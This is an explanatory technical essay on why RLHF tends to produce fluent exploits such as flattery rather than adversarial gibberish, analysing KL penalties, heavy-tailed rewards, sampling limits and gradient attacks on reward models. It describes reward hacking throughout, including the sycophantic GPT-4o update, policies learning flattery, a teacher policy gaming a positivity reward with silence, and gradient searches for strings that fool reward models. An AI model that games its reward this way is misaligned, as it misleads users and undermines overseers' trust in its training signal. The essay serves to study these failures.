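# Why reinforcement learning from human feedback finds fluent exploits rather than adversarial gibberish

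## Two ways to search for a reward model's errors

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known through ChatGPT, trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. Developers use it when nobody can write down a formula for a good answer but people can say which of two answers they prefer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks the basic recipe into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's request. They then collect human preferences and fit a second model, the reward model, to them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score well on the reward model.

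A reward model is an imperfect substitute for human judgement. An exploit is a kind of response that the reward model scores well above its real quality. Training that keeps pushing for a higher score tends to find exploits, and overoptimization is the stage at which the score still rises while real quality falls. Most of the exploits found read as ordinary language. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o endorse nearly anything a user said, and withdrew it three days later. Lambert notes in *Lecture 9* of a companion course that the training run had looked good on the company's metrics.

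Reward models also score some strings higher than good answers, even though no person would take those strings for an answer. Training rarely finds them, but other search methods can.

### Tokens and scores

Language models handle text as tokens, such as words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) examines reward models built on Meta's Llama 3, which have vocabularies of about 128,000 tokens, and on Google's Gemma 2, which have about 256,000. Besides English words, these vocabularies contain fragments of other languages and of computer code, emoji, several kinds of blank space, and control tokens that users never see.

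A language model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the text so far. Sampling one token after another produces a response, and the response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, which is called a policy in reinforcement learning.

A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10^102 responses of twenty tokens. Almost all of them are nonsense, and a trained language model puts nearly all its probability on the tiny readable fraction. A reward model, however, gives a score to any string, readable or not.

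The usual reward model is itself a converted language model. Developers add a small layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of the response into a single number. They then show people a prompt with two responses and record which one each person chose. The standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that the probability of preferring one response depends only on the gap between the two scores:

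P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which comes to minimizing this loss over all the comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. Adding the same constant to every score changes neither the probability nor the loss, so a score of zero has no special meaning, and a score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores from the same reward model.

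In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of the method to language models, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to pick the best of four samples from a language model (their loss is the four-way version of the one above). People in such a set-up compare text that a language model would plausibly write, so they rarely see a row of shuffled code fragments and rarely get the chance to reject one. The loss therefore constrains scores on ordinary text, and the reward model extrapolates to everything else.

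### The training loop

Once the reward model exists, training runs as a loop. The policy draws several responses to a prompt, and the reward model scores each one. Suppose the scores are 1, 2, 3 and 6. Their average is 3, so the four responses stand at −2, −1, 0 and +3 relative to it. This difference from the average is the advantage. The training algorithm then changes the policy's parameters θ roughly as follows:

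change in θ ∝ advantage × ∇ log π(response)

Here π(response) is the probability that the policy gives the response, and ∇ marks the direction in parameter space that raises it. The update makes the response that scored 6 more probable and the two below-average responses less probable. The loop then repeats with new samples from the slightly changed policy. Ziegler and colleagues sampled two million responses in each run.

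Algorithms differ in how they estimate the average score and how they limit the size of each update. PPO, which Ziegler and colleagues used, trains an extra network to estimate the average. GRPO, which is newer, compares each response's score with the average for responses to the same prompt, much as in the example, and divides the difference by the spread of the scores. It gives every token in a response the same advantage, so any filler in the best response becomes more probable along with the good parts.

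The loop uses only the reward model's scores. It doesn't use the reward model's gradients, which measure how a score would change with small changes in the input. (The ∇ in the update is the policy's gradient, not the reward model's.) A response that the policy never samples has no direct effect on training, however high it would have scored.

Most versions add one more ingredient. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, the reference policy, and charge the trained policy for moving away from it. The measure of movement is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

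KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)], summed over all responses y

The divergence is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the reference policy splits its probability evenly between two answers and the trained policy gives one of them 90%, the divergence is 0.37 nats. Because the average is taken over the trained policy's own responses, the divergence is largest when that policy often produces responses the reference policy would almost never produce. It is much smaller when the trained policy merely stops writing some of the things it used to write.

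Nobody can sum over 10^102 responses, so the software estimates the divergence from the samples it already has. For each sampled response it takes the log-probability under the current policy, subtracts the log-probability under the reference policy, multiplies by a coefficient β and deducts the result from the score:

R(y) = r(y) − β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

On average the deduction equals β for each nat of divergence. This is the KL penalty.

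Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy's output varied and keeps the policy from straying too far from the range of text where the reward model is valid. In their style tasks, labelers judged only whether a continuation was, say, happy or vividly descriptive, so the design relied partly on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. They wrote that optimizing a sentiment score without the penalty would lead to incoherent continuations.

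Developers have varied in how strongly they apply the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues often adjusted β automatically to hold the divergence near a target, such as 10 nats for the happy continuations. Lambert says in *Lecture 10* of the same course that current practice is to use a small fixed β or, in many recipes for reasoning models and agents, no penalty at all, as with the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3. Many of those recipes reward answers that a program can check. Such rewards are much less prone to overoptimization than reward model scores, so the recipes' success without a penalty is weak evidence about what would happen with a reward model.

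### A gradient attack, step by step

Anyone who holds a reward model's weights can search it in a quite different way. The weights make it possible to calculate both the score of a string and the gradients of that score. A gradient attack uses those gradients to choose which tokens to change. Christian and colleagues adapted a standard algorithm of this type, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), to look for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to prompts such as "What is the best thing ever?" In outline the search for a high score goes like this:

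1. Fix a prompt and choose a starting string as the response. In some runs Christian and colleagues started from a row of x's, in others from sensible sentences saying that the matter is subjective.
2. Calculate the gradient of the score at each position in the string. The network converts tokens into lists of numbers before doing anything else, so the gradient yields a quick estimate of how much each possible swap would raise the score.
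3. Shortlist the most promising swaps at each position.
4. Run the reward model on the candidate strings to get their true scores. The estimates are rough, because a gradient describes small changes and replacing one token with another is a large one.
5. Keep the best candidate and go back to step 2.

The search only swaps tokens, so the result has as many tokens as the starting string. No step checks whether the string is readable.

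The search takes a modest amount of computing time. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ran a faster variant against Starling 7B-alpha, an openly available reward model. Their run used 133-token strings, three candidate tokens per position and 1,000 rounds, and took about eight hours. The best string scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for ordinary output from a chat model.

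### What differs between the two

| | Reinforcement learning | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|
| Information used | Scores only | Scores and the reward model's gradients |
| What changes | A distribution over responses, for every prompt in training | One string, usually for one prompt |
| Starting point | A pretrained model that already writes fluent text | Any string, such as a row of x's |
| Source of new candidates | The policy's own samples | Any token in the vocabulary, at any position |
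| Constraints | The KL penalty, where developers use one | Number of tokens and number of rounds |

Because these differences occur together, it is hard to tell which one explains the results. When reinforcement learning produces flattery and a gradient attack on a similar reward model produces gibberish, the cause might be the missing gradients, the fluent starting point, the penalty or some mixture. If the penalty is the main cause, removing it should lead reinforcement learning to produce gibberish too, whereas if the starting point is the main cause, removing the penalty may change little.

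The two searches also have different goals. A gradient attack needs only one high-scoring string, while reinforcement learning raises the average score of everything the policy writes. A string that the policy produces once in a trillion samples adds almost nothing to that average, whatever its score.

### Three things that pass for gibberish

People use "gibberish" loosely for at least three kinds of output, and an example of one is easily mistaken for evidence about another.

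An adversarial string is a meaningless sequence of tokens found by searching for a high reward-model score. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. A top-ranked reward model scored the story that OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote at 30.63, and it scored a string that repeated "Enumeration", "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule" among scraps of several languages at 43.75. Sequences of random tokens averaged −3.42 on the same reward model, and none outscored the GPT-5 answer to its prompt, so finding an adversarial string takes a search.

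Word salad consists of recognisable words, often repeated, in no grammatical order. The reward model scores these words highly anyway. One of the highest-scoring responses that Christian and colleagues found to the question about the best thing ever ends "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" and scored 9.68. Code-like fragments scored lowest, down to −16.97. On this small reward model, with two billion parameters, the gradient attack moved towards warm words and away from code, though the text became ungrammatical. So a gradient attack does not always lead to adversarial strings.

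Drift is a gradual change in a policy's language during training. Lambert's textbook lists repeated text, switches between languages and too many special characters among the signs that optimization has gone wrong. Seeing these signs in a model's output does not establish that the reward model scores them highly. A policy can start mixing languages simply because nothing in the reward favors keeping to one.

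Ordinary training sometimes produces text close to an adversarial string. Lambert also mentions policies that repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model raises their score. Such text is an exploit only if the reward model scores it higher than a plain, competent answer to the same prompt.

### The question

Reinforcement learning against a reward model usually ends in padding, flattery and confident wrong argument, even though the same reward model may give a higher score to a meaningless string. The string about the girl and her dog is an exception. Zhang and colleagues found it by reinforcement learning, using only scores and no gradients from the reward model. But they departed from the normal set-up by switching off the KL penalty and by passing the policy's tokens through a fixed scramble of the vocabulary before the reward model scored them, so fluent writing from the policy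 reached the reward model as nonsense. After training, all 800 of the responses they tested outscored GPT-5's answers.

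## What the KL penalty charges for fluent and unreadable exploits

The KL penalty could plausibly explain why trained policies stay readable, since the reference policy would almost never write an adversarial string. The penalised objective has an exact solution, so we can calculate the penalty a policy would incur for writing one.

### The best policy under the penalty

Training with the penalty looks for the policy π that maximises

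J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over the policy's own responses. Writing out the divergence and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

J(π) = −β E[ ln( π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ) ]

The quantity π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) is large for responses that the reference policy is likely to write and the reward model scores highly. Its values don't add up to 1. Dividing by their sum, Z, turns them into a proper probability distribution:

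π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula by calculus and describes it as an exponential tilting of the original policy.

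The tilt is easiest to see by comparing two responses, a and b:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

Raising a response's score by β multiplies its odds by e, or about 2.7. If β is 0.1, one extra point multiplies them by about 22,000.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, which describes how likely each response is before preferences are considered. The factor exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence from the reward model, and π* is the posterior. On this reading, training aims to approximate a distribution in which a response's probability depends on both its score and its prior probability, rather than to find the highest-scoring response. Similarly, a doctor weighs a strong positive test result against the rarity of the disease.

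If β is zero, the prior has no effect, and the best policy puts all its probability on whichever response scores highest. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward model. They credit the success of RLHF to the penalty more than to maximising reward. They argue that reinforcement learning degenerates without the penalty, while some methods that fit a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well.

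A commenter on the forum version, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, would rather capture what people actually want and optimise that, and thought that staying close to the original distribution "feels like more of a hack". The objection has some force here, because a model of human writing assigns probability according to what people tend to write, which has little to do with quality. It therefore gives low probability to gibberish and quite high probability to flattery.

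### The cost of a habit

Suppose that 5% of the reference policy's responses contain flattery. The cheapest way to flatter every time is to drop the other 95% and leave the flattering responses in their old proportions. Each of them becomes 20 times as probable as before, so the logarithm of the ratio is ln 20 for every response the new policy writes, and the divergence is 3.0 nats. In general, always producing a feature with base rate p costs at least

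−ln p nats

A feature found in half of all responses adds 0.7 nats to the KL divergence. One found in 1 of every 1,000 responses adds 6.9 nats, and one with a base rate of 10^−20 adds 46.

The KL penalty depends on the base rate of the whole class of responses, not on the probability of any one response. Any particular flattering paragraph is extremely improbable, but there are so many flattering paragraphs that together they make up 5% of the output.

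A toy case shows what the formula does with these costs. Let the policy choose between three kinds of response:

- a plain answer, with base rate 0.95 and reward 0
- a flattering answer, with base rate 0.05 and reward 1
- an adversarial string, with base rate 10^−20 and reward 5

The best policy then depends on β as follows:

| β | Plain | Flattering | String |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 12.5% | about 10^−18 |
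| 0.2 | 11.3% | 88.7% | about 10^−10 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 95.4% | 4.5% |
| 0.08 | under 0.01% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The string has five times the reward of flattery, but its 4 extra points come with 43 extra nats of KL divergence. It becomes more likely than flattery only when β falls below 4/43, or about 0.093. The change is abrupt, and at β = 0.08 the policy produces almost nothing but the string.

Over most of the range of β, the KL penalty determines which exploit the optimal policy uses but doesn't prevent exploitation, and a moderate penalty favors the fluent exploit. At β = 0.2, the optimal policy essentially never produces the unreadable string but still flatters people almost nine times out of ten.

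These values of β are meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten raises all the thresholds tenfold, so a β that is strict for one reward model may be lax for another.

It also matters whether developers fix β or the KL divergence. Suppose they hold the divergence at 10 nats, one of the targets that Ziegler and colleagues used. In the toy case, flattery can produce at most 3 nats. An automatic controller would keep lowering β to reach the target, until at a β of about 0.096 the policy wrote the unreadable string 17% of the time. The toy case exaggerates this danger, because real text gives a policy many more fluent ways to diverge, such as length, formatting and a confident tone. But it shows that a fixed target can push a policy towards unreadable strings once it has exhausted the fluent exploits.

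### The price of a real string

The base rate of 10^−20 is an invented figure, and Kwa and colleagues measured a much lower probability for the string that their gradient search found on the reward model Starling 7B-alpha. Their reference policy, Meta's chat model Llama 2 7B-chat, gave the 133-token string a log-probability of −1,339.70 (about −10 nats per token), which is a probability of about 10^−582.

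They then considered a policy that behaves like Llama 2 99% of the time and writes the string the other 1%. If q is the string's original probability and α its new one, the divergence is approximately

α ln(α/q) = 0.01 × (1,339.70 − 4.61) = 13.35 nats

This raises the policy's average reward by about 0.026 points. (The printed calculation subtracts an ordinary score of 0.33 from the string's 2.24, but the stated gain requires an ordinary score of −0.33, so a minus sign seems to be missing.) Kwa and colleagues note that the policy would gain far more by using the same 13.35 nats to produce only the best one in about 630,000 of its ordinary responses.

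A policy that always writes the string has a KL divergence of 1,340 nats from the reference policy and gains 2.57 points of reward. After the KL penalty, it scores higher than the reference policy only if β is below 2.57/1,340, or about 0.002. β would have to be even lower for it to outscore a policy that had already learned some fluent exploits.

Two things could weaken this result. First, a policy wouldn't have to produce only one string. If many similar strings scored as well, the KL penalty would depend on their combined probability, which Kwa and colleagues didn't estimate. But there would have to be an enormous number of them, because lowering the penalty to the toy string's 46 nats would require a combined probability 10^562 times that of the one string.

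Second, other reward models have wider scales and larger errors. In the example by Zhang, Huo and colleagues, the string about the girl and her dog outscored GPT-5's story by 13 points. If that string were as improbable as the one on Starling, it would still outscore the story after the KL penalty whenever β was below about 0.01. Some developers use values that small, so the penalty's margin of safety isn't always as wide as the Starling figures suggest.

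### When rewards grow faster than the price

The formula for π* works only if the sum Z is finite. Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses, and if very high rewards aren't rare enough it is infinite for every β. The penalised objective then has no maximum. This is the case that the theorems in *Catastrophic Goodhart* deal with. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, according to which a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.)

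A distribution of rewards is heavy-tailed if the chance of a reward above x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. Suppose the chance is 1/x³, so that one response in a billion from the original policy scores above 1,000. A new policy that writes such responses 1% of the time raises the average reward by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence from the original of 0.15 nats. A policy that scores above a million once in 100,000 responses also gains at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. As the rewards get more extreme, the KL divergence needed for the same gain approaches zero.

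Now suppose the chance of a score above x is e^(−x), which is a light-tailed distribution. A score above 1,000 is so rare to begin with that writing such responses 1% of the time adds about 10 nats of KL divergence. The rarer and larger rewards also add about 10 nats, so going to extremes doesn't reduce the penalty.

Kwa and colleagues prove that this holds generally. When the reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Limiting the divergence does limit the average reward if the reward is light-tailed.

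To connect this with real quality, they split the reward into true quality plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality is light-tailed, some policies get enormous reward with almost no divergence and no more quality than the reference policy. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. If error and quality are instead both light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy's average quality grows without limit as β goes to zero, despite the errors.

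A real model can write only finitely many responses of a given length, so its rewards have a maximum and can't strictly be heavy-tailed. The practical question is whether they behave like heavy-tailed rewards over the range that training can reach.

Kwa and colleagues looked for signs of this in two reward models. Scores from a small one, based on the language model Pythia 1.4B, followed a roughly normal distribution over 30,000 strings of random tokens. Starling's scores were also close to normal on 16,000 responses from Llama 2, though its scores on random strings were harder to classify. A normal distribution is light-tailed. Samples of this size can't provide evidence about events with a probability of 10^−582, so the gradient search was needed as well. The best string it found scored far too low to offset its KL penalty. They acknowledge that the search covered only a minute part of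 the possible strings.

Kwa and colleagues also built a heavy-tailed reward by adding an error term based on how many times a response contained the word "the". They trained Pythia 1B on it with an automatically adjusted KL penalty. Midway through, the model wrote reasonable text with too many "the"s. Later it wrote almost nothing but "the", and the reward passed a billion. So a KL penalty can fail to keep text readable if the reward is extreme enough. The experiment shows less about ordinary reward models, because they designed the error themselves. They also note that clipping the rewards would have prevented the result.

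A reader of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post with an earlier version of the theorems, objected that training would normally have to encounter some of the extreme rewards to learn such a policy, and that rewards that large would be trivial to spot as outliers. The reply conceded this for present methods, and the post's claim that such policies could be "impossible" to tell from the original policy was changed to "difficult". The remaining worry was about future training methods where developers can't inspect the rewards.

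### Why light tails are not enough

The KL penalty may not stop a policy from exploiting reward model errors, even though today's reward models look light-tailed. The theorem that would guarantee that protection assumes that error and quality are independent, and they almost certainly aren't. For example, flattery raises a response's score but makes the response worse.

Independence between error and quality can't be replaced by the weaker assumption that errors average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example that meets the weaker assumption, but in which only middling responses have any errors. Nearly all the highest scores then go to middling responses whose errors happened to be in their favor, so selecting harder never delivers excellent ones. Kwa and colleagues think some dependence between error and quality explains why experimenters see overoptimization even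 with light-tailed reward models, though they allow that a better search might find heavy tails.

They conclude that the penalty alone cannot explain the success of RLHF. Korbak and colleagues give it more credit, but the two papers are partly answering different questions. The penalty can keep a policy close to human writing, which is Korbak and colleagues' main concern, but it can't make the policy prefer good human writing to bad. On readability, the Starling figures suggest that a penalty of ordinary size would be enough to rule out the known string at the optimum. They don't show that the penalty is necessary, because training may never come across the string.

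The theorems have also prompted a proposal to replace the penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, accept the diagnosis and recommend Rényi divergence instead. For an order α above 1 it is

D_α(π ‖ π_ref) = 1/(α − 1) × ln E[ (π(y)/π_ref(y))^(α−1) ]

with the average again over the policy's own responses. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. Rényi divergence averages a power of the ratio, so a few huge ratios dominate it.

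The Rényi divergence of order 2 penalizes rare use of an exploit much more than the KL divergence does. When a policy writes the toy string (base rate 10^−20) 1% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.4 nats and the Rényi divergence is 37. For the string on Starling, the figures are 13 and about 1,330. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that limiting this Rényi divergence also limits the average reward for a broad family of heavy-tailed distributions.

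They tested the idea by raising reward-model scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs, which makes the tails heavy without changing the order of the responses. As training went on, the score from a second, stronger reward model rose and then fell under a KL penalty, but rose and levelled off under the Rényi penalty. They had to create the heavy tails artificially because they too found that common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

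A second test used a version of the token-scrambling attack by Zhang, Huo and colleagues, with a penalty added. The KL penalty again let the target score rise while an outside score eventually fell, and the Rényi penalty did better. This is weaker evidence about readability than it might appear. Because the tokens are scrambled, a penalty for departing from ordinary text can't penalize the policy more heavily when the reward model's input is gibberish. The outside score also came from another reward model, which scored the same kind of gibberish.

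### Cheap ways to behave badly

So far we have treated low divergence as a sign that a policy still writes like a person. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that it isn't, because the reference policy only imitates human writers and a policy can stay close to it while writing very differently from them.

An example with one action proves this. Suppose people never take a certain action, but a model that imitates them takes it one time in a thousand because it can't rule the action out. A policy identical to the model has zero KL divergence from the model and infinite KL divergence from the people.

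Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about human behavior and gives shorter ones more weight. One such hypothesis is that people carry on as usual until some unprecedented event, then maximise the reward. Data from before the event can't count against this hypothesis, because it makes the same predictions as the truth until then. The imitator therefore keeps giving it a weight of about 2^(−k) relative to the truth, where k is the number of extra bits needed to describe it. A policy that behaves this way after the event incurs the same KL penalty as any other habit, about 14 nats if k is 20. More training data lowers the weight only indirectly, by making simple unprecedented events harder to find, and this happens extremely slowly.

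Real language models aren't ideal imitators, and the theorem only shows that simple misbehavior has a low KL penalty. The extra bits must include a description of the reward. Adding up rewards takes very few bits to describe, but a reward model has billions of parameters, so the theorem gives no particular reason to expect a low penalty for adversarial strings.

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model, as the reference policy. The trained policy wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, Mixtral wrote the student's, and the reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. With an ordinary per-token penalty, either the policy found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty was so strong that the policy never learned anything. They instead gave each 256-token conversation a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats and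 designed the policy so that it could not exceed this limit.

With 20 nats of KL divergence, the policy learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half marks, and mutual silence reliably produced empty replies. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. After that, Mixtral itself assigned high probability to further silence, so continuing it added almost no divergence. The 10-nat policy did the same less consistently. Comparing transcripts, GPT-3.5 chose the original model's teacher over the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time.

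With a KL budget of ten nats, a policy can always do something that the base model does 1 time in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly responds to a student with silence in even 1 in 22,000 real conversations, so the policy had probably diverged more from human behavior than from Mixtral's. They also found that spreading the same total budget over a longer conversation didn't weaken the effect, so they advise developers to monitor total divergence rather than the average per token.

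The KL penalty is large for text that is improbable under the reference policy, which overlaps with unreadable text but isn't the same thing. The string on Starling is improbable at every token and incurs a penalty of 1,340 nats, while silence is improbable at only one or two tokens and incurs under 20. Repeating a word also keeps the penalty low, since a language model soon assigns the repetition a high probability. The KL penalty is therefore a much better defense against adversarial strings than against monotonous degenerate text.

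A Rényi penalty wouldn't help much with the silent teacher, because a steady habit has a divergence of −ln p nats at any order. Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference policy instead. Their version considers many plausible models of the human writers and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. It asks a person for help when the resulting probabilities are too low to act on. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for a language model.

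## Why sampling from a pretrained model rarely reaches adversarial strings

Reinforcement learning samples from the current policy and makes the higher-scoring samples more probable. At the start, those samples come from a model that learned to write by imitating people. Training might therefore miss adversarial strings because it never samples them, whether or not there is a KL penalty. This could happen even though the best possible policy without the penalty would write only the highest-scoring string, readable or not.

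### A response that never appears

With no penalty, the policy's average reward on a prompt is

V(θ) = Σ π(y) r(y), summed over all responses y

The scores don't depend on the policy's parameters θ, so the gradient of V is Σ r(y) ∇π(y). Since ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇ log π(y), this equals Σ π(y) r(y) ∇ log π(y). Subtracting the average score from every r(y) changes nothing, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and the gradient of their total is zero. That leaves

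∇V = Σ π(y) A(y) ∇ log π(y)

where A(y) is the advantage. Each response affects the update in proportion to its advantage and to its probability. A very high score can make up for a low probability in principle, but reward models give scores in the tens at most, and the probabilities are far smaller than that.

The software can't calculate the full sum, so it draws k responses and uses

estimate = (1/k) Σ A(y_i) ∇ log π(y_i), summed over the k samples

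A response that isn't sampled adds nothing to this sum. Ziegler and colleagues sampled two million responses in each run. A string as improbable as the one on Starling (10^−582) would appear an average of 2 × 10^−576 times in a sample of that size.

More computing power barely helps, because the range of responses that sampling can reach, measured in nats, grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples. Two million samples should include at least one response of any kind that makes up more than 1 in two million of the policy's output, which corresponds to a negative log probability of 14.5 nats. A billion samples extend the range to 20.7 nats, and a trillion to 27.6.

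These figures are for a single string, and nobody has measured how often a policy would write any high-scoring nonsense. But nonsense that a policy writes by accident is unlikely to score highly. On the reward model that Zhang, Huo and colleagues attacked, random token sequences scored far below GPT-5's answers. Accidental gibberish would normally have a negative advantage, so the update would make it less probable.

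### Common exploits grow first

The effect of probability is easiest to see in a policy with one adjustable number for each response. A softmax turns these numbers into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The gradient of V with respect to the number for response y is then π(y) × A(y).

In the toy case from the previous section, with β set to zero, the average reward starts at 0.05. The gradient is therefore about 0.05 for flattery (base rate 0.05, reward 1) and 5 × 10^−20 for the adversarial string (base rate 10^−20, reward 5). Flattery's gradient is 10^18 times as large, even though the string is the best response and has five times the advantage. As flattery becomes more common, its gradient grows further.

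Researchers met this problem in machine translation before RLHF became common. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) simulated a softmax policy that chose one token from a vocabulary of 30,715, with starting probabilities taken from a real translation model. The correct token earned a reward of 2, the ten tokens that were most probable at the start earned 1, and all others earned nothing. If the correct token started in second place, training made it the most probable one within 100,000 steps. If it started third or fourth, it did not reach first place in that time. If it started below fourth, its probability had hardly risen after a million steps.

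They then trained an actual German-English system. BLEU, the usual measure of translation quality, rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a constant reward of 1, it rose to 30.72. A constant reward contains no information about quality, so they suspected that much of the gain came from a side effect. When every sample gets a positive reward, each update tends to raise the probability of whatever was sampled, which is usually something the policy already gave a high probability. The distribution becomes more concentrated on the tokens that were already most likely.

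Their pessimism has not held up, since reinforcement learning now improves language models a great deal on tasks with checkable answers. Current methods also subtract an average score, so a constant reward would give no update. But progress in RLHF still depends heavily on where the desired output starts in the model's ranking. In the simulation, fifth place was already too low. The tokens in the Starling string had an average log-probability of −10 nats, or about 1 in 24,000. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so these tokens were, on average, only slightly more likely than tokens picked uniformly at random.

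### How many samples would be enough

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a lower bound on the number of samples needed. They use the penalised objective and compare its best policy, π*, with the reference policy. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between the two:

C_cov = max π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), over all prompts x and responses y

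Informally, C_cov is the number of responses someone would have to draw from the reference policy to get a high reward by chance. It is 20 for the earlier policy that raised flattery from 5% of responses to all of them, and about 10^582 if π* always writes the Starling string.

In their framework, an algorithm can learn about a response only by sampling it from a policy. The number of samples it needs is at least of the order of

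min{ C_cov, exp(R_max/β) }

where R_max is the largest possible reward, counting from zero. The second term is also a ceiling on coverage, because the best policy under the penalty can't make any response more than exp(R_max/β) times as probable as it was.

Together with the last section's results, this shows that weakening the penalty enough makes the Starling string optimal but no easier to find. While β is large, π* puts almost no probability on adversarial strings, so there are practically none to look for. Once β is small enough for the Starling string to dominate π*, C_cov is about 10^582.

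The proof uses a single prompt with one hidden response that earns a high reward. A list of d numbers, θ, describes each policy. A policy is unlikely to write the hidden response unless its θ points almost exactly in the right direction. An algorithm can try different directions, but the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with d. Otherwise it has to sample from the reference policy until the hidden response appears, which takes about C_cov draws. The full theorem requires d to be large relative to 1/β and has a smaller exponent in the second term. It also does not cover algorithms that collect rewards for at least an eighth as many responses as exist, but collecting that many is impossible for real text.

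Foster and colleagues prove this for linear softmax policies, which have the form

π_θ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩ / β)

Here φ(x, y) is a fixed list of d features of the prompt and response, and ⟨θ, φ⟩ is their sum weighted by θ. This class includes language models where training changes only the last layer. Real training usually changes much more of the network, but Foster and colleagues mention some evidence that fine-tuning larger parts behaves similarly.

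The bound is also a worst case. No algorithm can handle every problem of this type with fewer samples, but a particular problem may be much easier. Foster and colleagues are interested in good responses, such as a new and correct proof. The mathematics allows any reward function, including a faulty one. But applying the bound to adversarial strings means assuming that they are as hard to find with real reward models as the one response is in the proof of the bound.

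Better exploration would not remove the problem. Some algorithms add a bonus for trying unfamiliar responses and can work with few reward measurements even when coverage is poor, but nobody knows how to run them efficiently. Foster and colleagues' algorithm also needs few reward measurements, but the number of samples it draws still grows with C_cov. Ordinary RLHF uses neither approach and explores only through random sampling from the model being trained.

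### Reaching a string in small steps

But the policy changes during training. Each new batch comes from the latest policy, so a string with a probability of 10^−582 at the start could become much more probable after thousands of updates.

The arithmetic supports this objection, so an extremely low starting probability doesn't prove that a string is out of reach. Suppose each stage of training takes a behavior that appears in one of 10,000 responses and makes it the policy's usual behavior. Each stage would cover 9.2 nats, so 146 stages would cover the Starling string's 1,340 nats. At 10,000 samples per stage, this would take about 1.5 million samples, fewer than Ziegler and colleagues used.

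Training can reach an adversarial string gradually only if the intermediate responses each score above the policy's average at the time. A half-garbled answer has to outscore the fluent answers sampled alongside it. This becomes harder as training goes on, because fluent exploits keep raising the average. Fluent exploits also get reinforced more often. If flattery appears in 5% of responses and a stray code fragment in 1 of 10,000, the policy gets 500 examples of flattery for every example of the fragment.

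The Foster bound also covers algorithms that sample from partly trained policies, so in the worst case updating the policy does not help. But in that worst case no path of rising reward leads to the adversarial string, and real reward models may have some such paths. Some of Christian and colleagues' gradient attacks led from sensible sentences to ungrammatical text, which suggests that paths of rising reward out of fluent text exist, at least on the small reward model they attacked.

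A policy would have great trouble following such a route. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a 20-token response allows about 2.6 million single-token swaps. A gradient attack can shortlist the promising ones, but the policy can only sample them by chance, and it gives nearly all its probability to swaps that leave the text readable. Even if it sampled the right swap once, a slight gain in score could easily be lost in the ordinary variation in scores between responses.

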